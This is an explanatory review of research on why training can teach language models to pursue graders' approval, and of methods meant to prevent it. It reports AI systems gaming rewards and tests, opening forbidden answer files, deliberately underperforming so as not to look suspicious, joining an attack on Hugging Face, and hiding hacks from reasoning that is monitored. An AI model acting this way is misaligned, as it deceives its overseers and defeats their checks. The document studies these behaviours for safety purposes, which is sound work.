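The argument is weaker for a model that already thinks about graders some of the time. Suppose that 1% of a model's answers come from a general tendency to follow the grader, and the rest from a tendency to follow the user's intent. Both kinds of answer earn a reward of 1, except in 5% of tasks, where the grader wants something the user doesn't and the intent-following answer earns nothing. Following the grader then earns 0.05 more on average. If training multiplies the odds of this tendency by $e^{0.05\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ is the amount of training, the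 tendency will account for half of all answers when

$$\gamma = \frac{\ln 99}{0.05} \approx 92$$

The share stays at 1% if the grader never makes such mistakes. Training can't strengthen thoughts about the grader in a model that never has them, however bad the grader is. Pretraining may matter to this debate because it gives the model a concept of being graded before the first reward, which makes a share of exactly zero unlikely. Real training also changes the tendencies themselves, so the calculation shows only which way training pushes the share.

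A tendency to follow the grader can also earn reward in many kinds of task. A model can consider what the grader will check in nearly any environment, whereas a trick for one set of unit tests is useless in the next environment. Højmark and colleagues therefore expect further reinforcement learning to favour this tendency.

The o3 results are compatible with Turner's claim that reward need not become a goal. In one run, without safety training, the model's behaviour came to depend much more on its beliefs about the grader. A fixed habit can't easily explain this, because both copies of the late checkpoint started with the same habits and differed only in what they had learned from the documents. But the results don't show that the model valued reward for its own sake. A model might follow its grader to avoid modification, or because it takes the grader's preference as the best guide to what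 it should do. The definition of reward-seeking covers all of these motives.

Two further cases from 2026 have the same ambiguity. In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation used an unsanctioned message board, and many joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, reported that agents spent days trying to make the scorer accept cheats. Such persistent and adaptable effort looks more like pursuing a score than like a habit, though the evaluation had an explicit score to pursue.

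The other case comes from Anthropic's April system card for Claude Mythos Preview. According to Højmark and colleagues, the card describes a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model clearly considered that someone might check its work, but its aim could have been to protect its score or simply to avoid getting caught.

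## Can training be made to select the intended concept?

To keep a model from following its grader instead of their intent, developers can change the training examples, the instructions that accompany them, the model's activations during training, the reward or the pretraining text. These methods have had some striking successes, mostly in experiments where researchers knew exactly which shortcut the model should avoid. It is harder to say in advance where a grader's approval will differ from what the developers intend.

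### Conflict examples

The most direct method is to add conflict examples whose labels follow the intended concept. Moving the coin in 2% of CoinRun levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it, and pretrained language models sometimes need a smaller share. But someone has to know the intended answer to label these examples correctly. An expert who reads the whole boiler trial can mark down a summary that leaves out page 41. If the model summarises a security audit that nobody can check, the label records only what a person believes, and adding more such labels favours learning to win approval over learning the intended concept.

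Developers can create more of these cases by choosing the answer first. If they write a report and bury a decisive finding in it, they know a faithful summary must include that finding, and they don't need a rater to spot it. This assumes that the model will treat real reports like the constructed ones. If the planted findings share a feature, such as an abrupt change of tone, the model may learn to summarize faithfully only when it detects that feature.

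Even if every label is right, a reward-seeking model may learn only what the grader now rewards. This is one way reward-seeking might persist through safety training.

Sometimes training produces an unintended behaviour without any single example being at fault. Blank and colleagues found that the open model OLMo 3 became much more sycophantic during preference training, although hardly any of the training answers looked sycophantic. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, by researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire, reproduced this result. A language model used as a judge flagged sycophancy in under 1% of the training pairs, and more often in the rejected answers than in the preferred ones. Removing 30,000 pairs that activated a sycophancy probe reduced the behaviour only slightly.

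The likely cause is how OLMo's developers made the pairs. Most of the preferred answers came from a large Qwen model, and most of the rejected ones came from a small Qwen model. The large model is more than ten times as sycophantic as the small one. Training on many such pairs may have taught OLMo to resemble the large model, including in ways that don't show in any individual answer. If so, an expert reviewing the pairs would find no bad labels to correct.

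The benefit of cleaner data also depends on the task. When Shuieh and colleagues raised the share of training examples containing a shortcut from 10% to 90%, accuracy fell sharply on one question-answering task but changed little on arithmetic problems.

### Asking for the proxy during training

Inoculation prompting, which teams led by Nevan Wichers and Daniel Tan described in 2025, keeps the flawed examples in the training data. Developers add an instruction to the training prompt that asks for the proxy behaviour. For example, if the training answers flatter the user, they add that this user wants flattery. They leave the instruction out in ordinary use and hope that the model will not flatter users without it.

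There is good evidence that the stated reason for a behaviour affects what a model learns from it. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues in which fine-tuning a model to write insecure code made it give misaligned answers to unrelated questions about ethics, history and personal advice. This effect is called emergent misalignment. It did not appear when the same code was given an educational purpose.

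An instruction to flatter can reduce how much the model learns to flatter from a training example. Suppose the model chooses between a flattering answer and a frank one, and gives the flattering one with probability $p$. Training on the flattering answer then pushes the model towards flattery in proportion to $1-p$. If the instruction raises $p$ from 0.1 to 0.9, the push falls from 0.9 to 0.1. The instruction already accounts for most of the behaviour, so the model's general tendencies need to change less.

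Inoculation prompting requires developers to know the proxy well enough to name it, and the training examples must contain behavior that the instruction explains. In the OLMo experiment, it did no better than lowering the learning rate, and reduced sycophancy only as much as it reduced everything else the model learned. The Goodfire researchers suspect that it failed because the individual answers contained too little visible sycophancy for the instruction to explain.

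The behaviour also has to stay attached to the instruction. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, investigated when this happens. They fine-tuned 120 models, using 15 system prompts and four behaviours that included sycophancy and reward hacking (earning reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring). Then they compared how often each model showed the behaviour under its training prompt and under other prompts:

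$$\Delta = B(\text{training prompt}) - \text{average } B(\text{other prompts})$$

Here $B$ measures how strongly the behaviour appears. Inoculation needs a large $\Delta$. Before fine-tuning, Zhao and colleagues also measured how far the model's average activations under each prompt were from those under its default prompt. $\Delta$ tended to be larger when this distance was greater, with a correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. Behaviour learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely. The study covered system prompts in general, so its evidence about inoculation is indirect, but it suggests that an inoculating prompt should be as unlike the model's usual prompt as possible.

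Earlier training can erase this separation. The researchers first trained a model to respond to ordinary web text under a "playful" prompt just as it did by default. When the model then learned sycophancy under that prompt, $\Delta$ was 5.6, compared with 26.0 without the earlier training. For reward hacking, it was about zero, compared with 18.5. Developers usually fine-tune in several stages, so an instruction that confines a behaviour in one company's model may not confine it in another's.

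Zhao and colleagues also tested a remedy that penalizes changes in how the model responds as a chosen reference persona. It cut reward hacking after reinforcement learning from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tested, and the model kept its gains in accuracy. But the penalty preserves the reference persona's existing traits, whether good or bad, so it would preserve sycophancy as well as honesty.

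Forbidding the proxy puts the prompt in conflict with the reward, though it seems a more natural instruction than requesting the proxy. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026), prohibitions delayed and reduced reward hacking but did not prevent it, and the models' written reasoning often hid or disguised what they were doing.

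### Blocking a concept inside the network

Helena Casademunt and colleagues proposed concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025. Developers find a direction $v$ of length 1 that represents the unwanted concept, and remove it from the activations while the model trains:

$$h \leftarrow h - (v \cdot h)\,v$$

During training, removing the direction that represents a proxy concept prevents the model from relying on it to reduce its loss. But the pretrained model may also have used that direction for legitimate purposes, so removing it can make the model worse at its task.

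Gilligan-Lee and colleagues address this with a method called GRASP, which leaves the activations alone and restricts what fine-tuning can add. It doesn't need labels for the unwanted concept either. Developers first fine-tune the model in the ordinary way and record the change in each weight matrix, $\Delta W$. They extract the strongest single pattern in that change, which consists of an input direction $v$ that it reads and an output direction $u$ that it writes. Then they discard the fine-tuned model and start again, this time subtracting the pattern from every gradient $g$:

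$$g \leftarrow g - \langle g, uv^\top\rangle\, uv^\top$$

Anything the pretrained model already did with the pattern remains, but the new training can't strengthen it.

Both methods reduced emergent misalignment in a coding model with 32 billion parameters. The task in this test was to write insecure code, so a successful method keeps that skill without spreading misalignment to other subjects. The misalignment figures exclude incoherent answers:

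| Method | Misaligned answers on general questions | Insecure code on the training task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| Concept ablation, first version | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| Concept ablation, second version | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| GRASP, two passes through the data | 0.0% | 86.2% |
| GRASP, three passes | 0.0% | 92.3% |

The two versions of concept ablation find their directions by different methods, but both rely on labels. GRASP also reduced misalignment from 2.7% to 0.5% in a small model trained on bad medical advice. In a third test, the researchers fine-tuned a model on financial advice from Reddit, 70% of it from posts with a right-wing slant. The probability of a right-leaning answer to other political questions rose from 34% to 47% with ordinary fine-tuning and to 40% with GRASP. The substance score of the model's financial answers fell from 1.69 out of 5 to 0.77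 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 0.99 with GRASP.

How can a method find the unwanted concept without being told what it is? GRASP assumes that the concept pushes every example in the same direction, while the task's own signal is spread over many patterns. It also assumes that the unwanted part is the stronger one, because the pretrained model didn't expect it. Let $S$ be the average strength of the unwanted pattern, $M$ the strength of the consistent part of the task's signal, and $r$ the number of patterns that signal is spread over. If we ignore an error that shrinks as the dataset grows, the overlap between the pattern GRASP finds and the unwanted one is at least

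$$1 - \frac{2M}{S\sqrt{r}}$$

where 1 would be a perfect match. With $r = 16$, this guarantees an overlap of 0.875 if the unwanted pattern is four times as strong as the task's signal and 0.5 if they are equally strong. If the unwanted pattern is only half as strong, the guarantee disappears.

A malicious motive behind ordinary code is surprising, so it fits these assumptions well. Approval fits them badly because good work earns approval in most human writing, so the two occurring together is unsurprising given a model's pretraining. The strongest pattern in a summariser's fine-tuning might even be faithfulness, in which case GRASP would block the intended concept. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues recommend inspecting the pattern before deciding whether to remove it, so a person still has to recognise the proxy.

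### Penalising reliance

The Goodfire researchers distinguish between expressing a concept and relying on it. A model should be able to notice that the council officer hopes the boiler controls work, as long as this doesn't alter the summary. Their method, reliance shaping, adds a penalty to the training loss. In its simplest form this is

$$\lambda\,(\nabla s \cdot v)^2$$

where $s$ is the model's score for an answer, $v$ is the direction of the unwanted concept and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The term in brackets measures how much the score would change if the activation moved a little along $v$.

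In the earlier linear model, approval was twice as strong as intent. When the two agreed throughout training, the trained model followed approval in every later conflict. Penalising reliance on approval adds $\lambda w_2^2$ to the loss. The only weights that then fit every example without a penalty are $(1, 0)$, so the model follows intent in every later conflict, even though the training data contain no conflicts.

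In the same calculation, the result depends heavily on which direction the developers penalise. If they penalise intent by mistake, training arrives at $(0, 0.5)$ and the model follows approval completely. With a smaller error, the model still follows approval more than intent if the chosen direction is more than about 27° away from approval's.

Reliance shaping worked well on photographs of birds whose backgrounds always matched the bird in training. Its penalty raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 51.6% with ordinary training to 93–97.7%. Finding the direction required only 64 unlabeled birds, each pasted onto both a land and a water background.

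This could be an advantage when people can't judge the answers, because developers wouldn't need to know which answer is right. To find a direction for "what this person wants to hear", they could show a model the same question from users hoping for opposite answers. It would still be hard to vary approval alone, because a user's hopes usually contain information about what the user needs. Removing a direction that includes both would make the model less helpful.

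Reliance shaping also worked on OLMo, where filtering and inoculation had failed. With one form of the penalty, the model learned nearly everything it normally would from the preference data, while its sycophancy stayed at the same level as before preference training. The method worked on models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. The researchers measured sycophancy by how often the model changed a factual answer when a user objected, so the result may not extend to hints or flattery.

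Language models may be able to help choose the direction. In one test, an image classifier had to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, but every patient with the condition in the training images also had a chest drain. Its accuracy on the worst group of patients was 33.3%, compared with 56.0% for a classifier trained on balanced data. The researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 judge which of the classifier's features were not themselves evidence of a collapsed lung. When they penalised reliance on those features, the classifier matched or exceeded the balanced result in several cases, although each group in the test set had only 25 patients.

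Here a language model had learned the intended concept, lung disease, and this helped to identify the proxy. That supports the hopeful view of pretraining. But a language model used to search the OLMo data for sycophancy found almost none, even though the data were making the model trained on them sycophantic.

The penalty can also stop working during training. When the Goodfire researchers penalised a fixed direction in the bird classifier, the network began to represent the background along a different one, so they had to keep recomputing the direction. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues saw something similar when they restricted gradients using a labelled direction instead of GRASP's. Misalignment rose from 0.6% after one pass through the data to 3.3% after two, apparently because the model had begun to represent the same persona along other directions.

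Erasing a concept from a model's activations may only change how the concept is encoded. After one erasure method was applied, a new linear probe could barely detect the background at the treated layer, with an AUC of 0.59. But a nonlinear probe still had an AUC above 0.98, and a linear probe could detect the background again within two layers.

### Putting a detector in the reward

In reinforcement learning, developers can subtract a detector's score from the reward. The Goodfire researchers call this method expression shaping. They tested it on a version of the number game Countdown. A model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, but its prompt gave only a range containing the target. The exact target was in a file that the model had been told not to open. A correct answer on the first attempt earned 1 point, a correct answer on the second earned 0.9, and failure earned nothing.

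The penalty came from a direction for cheating. In one version, the researchers computed it from examples of honest and dishonest solutions to other programming tasks. They scored each attempt by its highest reading along the direction and compared it with other attempts at the same problem:

$$r' = r - \lambda s$$

Here $r$ is the ordinary reward and $s$ is how many standard deviations the reading is above the group's average. The strength $\lambda$ was 0.4, but lower when the rewards within a group hardly differed.

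Without the penalty, the model went from opening the file in about 15% of attempts to opening it in all of them within ten updates. With the penalty, cheating nearly disappeared in about the same time, and by the end of training the model solved 96–98% of the problems without opening the file. Just discarding the attempts in which the model cheated worked in only one of three runs.

The researchers then gave the trained models chess puzzles with the best move in a forbidden file. None of the models had trained on chess:

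| Training on Countdown | Opened the forbidden chess file | Solved the puzzle without it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 26% |
| Ordinary reward | 99% | 1% |
| Penalty read from the model itself | At most 0.4% | 48–60% |
| Penalty read from a frozen model | At most 0.4% | 71% |

This is some of the best evidence that training can select between two ways of earning the same reward. Learning only to avoid one file in Countdown would not explain why a model also avoided a different file in chess. However, both tasks involve an explicitly forbidden file, so the models may have learned only to avoid such files rather than to be honest in general.

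The Countdown task had a second shortcut. The target was always the lowest number in the range, and a model that worked this out could succeed on the first attempt without opening the file. The researchers counted this as an honest solution. It broke no rule, but it would stop working if the targets were chosen differently. Blocking one proxy therefore doesn't guarantee that training will select the concept the developers intended.

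### When the detector stops working

Training can lower a detector's reading in two ways. If $\rho$ is the penalty for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, the gradient of its average is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\rho\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\,\rho\big]$$

The first term makes answers with a high reading less likely. The second changes the activations so that the same answer gets a lower reading. Developers can leave out the second term by treating the reading as a fixed number during each update, or by taking it from a separate frozen model.

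In Countdown, all of these versions stopped the cheating. The original detector's accuracy fell from 98% to 57%, close to chance, when the second term was included, but stayed at 87–90% without it. A newly trained linear probe reached 97–98% accuracy in every case, so the information was still there. But training a new probe requires labelled examples of cheating, which developers may not have once the model has stopped cheating in ways they recognise.

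Leaving out the second term doesn't remove all of the pressure. In a related experiment, the Goodfire researchers trained models to avoid harmful answers, using a frozen model's harmfulness reading as the entire reward. The average harmfulness score on a standard set of dangerous requests fell from about 0.70 to 0.01, but the models also refused 14–20% of safe requests that sounded dangerous. With much longer training, their answers became moralising lectures or repeated refusals, which weren't useful but still earned reward because the detector scored them as harmless.

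*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an accident of this kind at Google, involving a detector that reads text. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied, by mistake, to the model's written reasoning. Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent, so someone watching only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was hacking much less.

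In a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) states that features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, every 100 hacks at the start became 126, and the unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to about 46.

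In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacking in the other run, though both runs were small and don't prove that the same would happen in a production model. Dragan and Popa present the case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

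A model's written reasoning can become misleading even when no penalty specifically targets it. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, researchers added the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. The model still learned to hack, but its reasoning described an honest attempt to solve the problem. The original model would probably have written something similar, so honest-looking reasoning kept the penalty low while the hack earned the reward.

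These results make falling rates of cheating hard to interpret. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. The models might have become more honest, or they might have learned which kinds of cheating the tests detect. Evidence not used in training would help distinguish these explanations.

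Developers can preserve such evidence by keeping a detector out of training. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) act on the model's activations only while it is in use. They collected 103 long transcripts of Qwen3.5-27B attempting programming tasks with deliberately broken tests. An honest program couldn't pass these tests, so all 42 passes were hacks.

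From the model's reasoning, they computed one direction for sentences about hacking and another for sentences that declined to hack. The two were moderately similar, with a cosine of 0.35, possibly because both kinds of sentence tend to come just before the model acts. A detector built from the hacking sentences alone might therefore respond whenever the model was about to make a decision. Meek and colleagues subtracted one direction from the other and limited how far an activation could go along the result:

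$$h \leftarrow h - \max(0,\; v \cdot h - \tau)\,v$$

With a limit $\tau$ of 2, a reading of 5 becomes 2 and a reading of 1 stays the same. Capping readings this way significantly reduced hacking without a comparable loss of ability, and directions found in coding tasks also worked on other kinds of tasks. Adding a list of principles against reward hacking to the prompt was also effective, though the researchers expect prompts to become less effective in very long sessions.

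This method avoids the problem in Google's run because nothing trains the model to evade the limit. But it doesn't change which concept the model has learned to act on. If developers later use transcripts from the restricted model to train a new model, or keep adjusting the limit until the hacking rate looks good, they will again select for whatever the detector misses.

### Changing the pretraining text

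The last option is to strengthen the intended concept before fine-tuning. *The Best Way to Align an LLM*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues for this, drawing on 2023 work by Tomasz Korbak and colleagues and a later paper, *Safety Pretraining*. Developers add many examples of good AI behaviour to the pretraining data and mark passages as good or bad behaviour. The model learns to predict the marks along with the text. When the model is used, developers supply the mark for good behaviour or steer the model away from text that it would mark as bad.

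According to the essay, both papers found that this worked significantly better than teaching the same behaviour in fine-tuning. The essay also argues that it is safer than reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for finding any flaw in its grader. A model that only predicts text has no such incentive. If 1% of its training examples are bad, about 1% of its behaviour should be bad.

That argument holds only while the model is trained just to predict text. Most developers also use reinforcement learning, which can amplify a tendency behind only 1% of answers. The essay's solution is to stop using reinforcement learning for alignment, but developers would probably still use it to teach coding and other skills, and that training can also reward exploiting the grader.

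The added text would also have to strengthen intent more than it strengthens approval. The essay recommends including plenty of bad behaviour so that the model learns to recognise it, but this will probably strengthen some proxies too. The marks may still help by teaching the model to distinguish the two kinds of behaviour.

Someone also has to decide which passages to mark as good. If curators miss the flaw in a flattering answer or a misleading summary and mark it as good, the model will learn to associate the mark with what curators approve of. At the scale of pretraining, most of the marking has to be automatic, so the marks will contain a classifier's systematic mistakes. Correcting these mistakes is expensive if it means pretraining again. The essay suggests testing changes with fine-tuning first and moving only the successful ones into pretraining.

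Researchers can also deliberately strengthen a proxy by training on additional text. Before reinforcement learning, Hu and colleagues trained four models on documents about how their coding environment ran and tested programs. All four then learned to hack, although their prompts never mentioned it. It might therefore help to remove some text about graders as well as add text about good behaviour, but a model that writes software needs to know how tests work.
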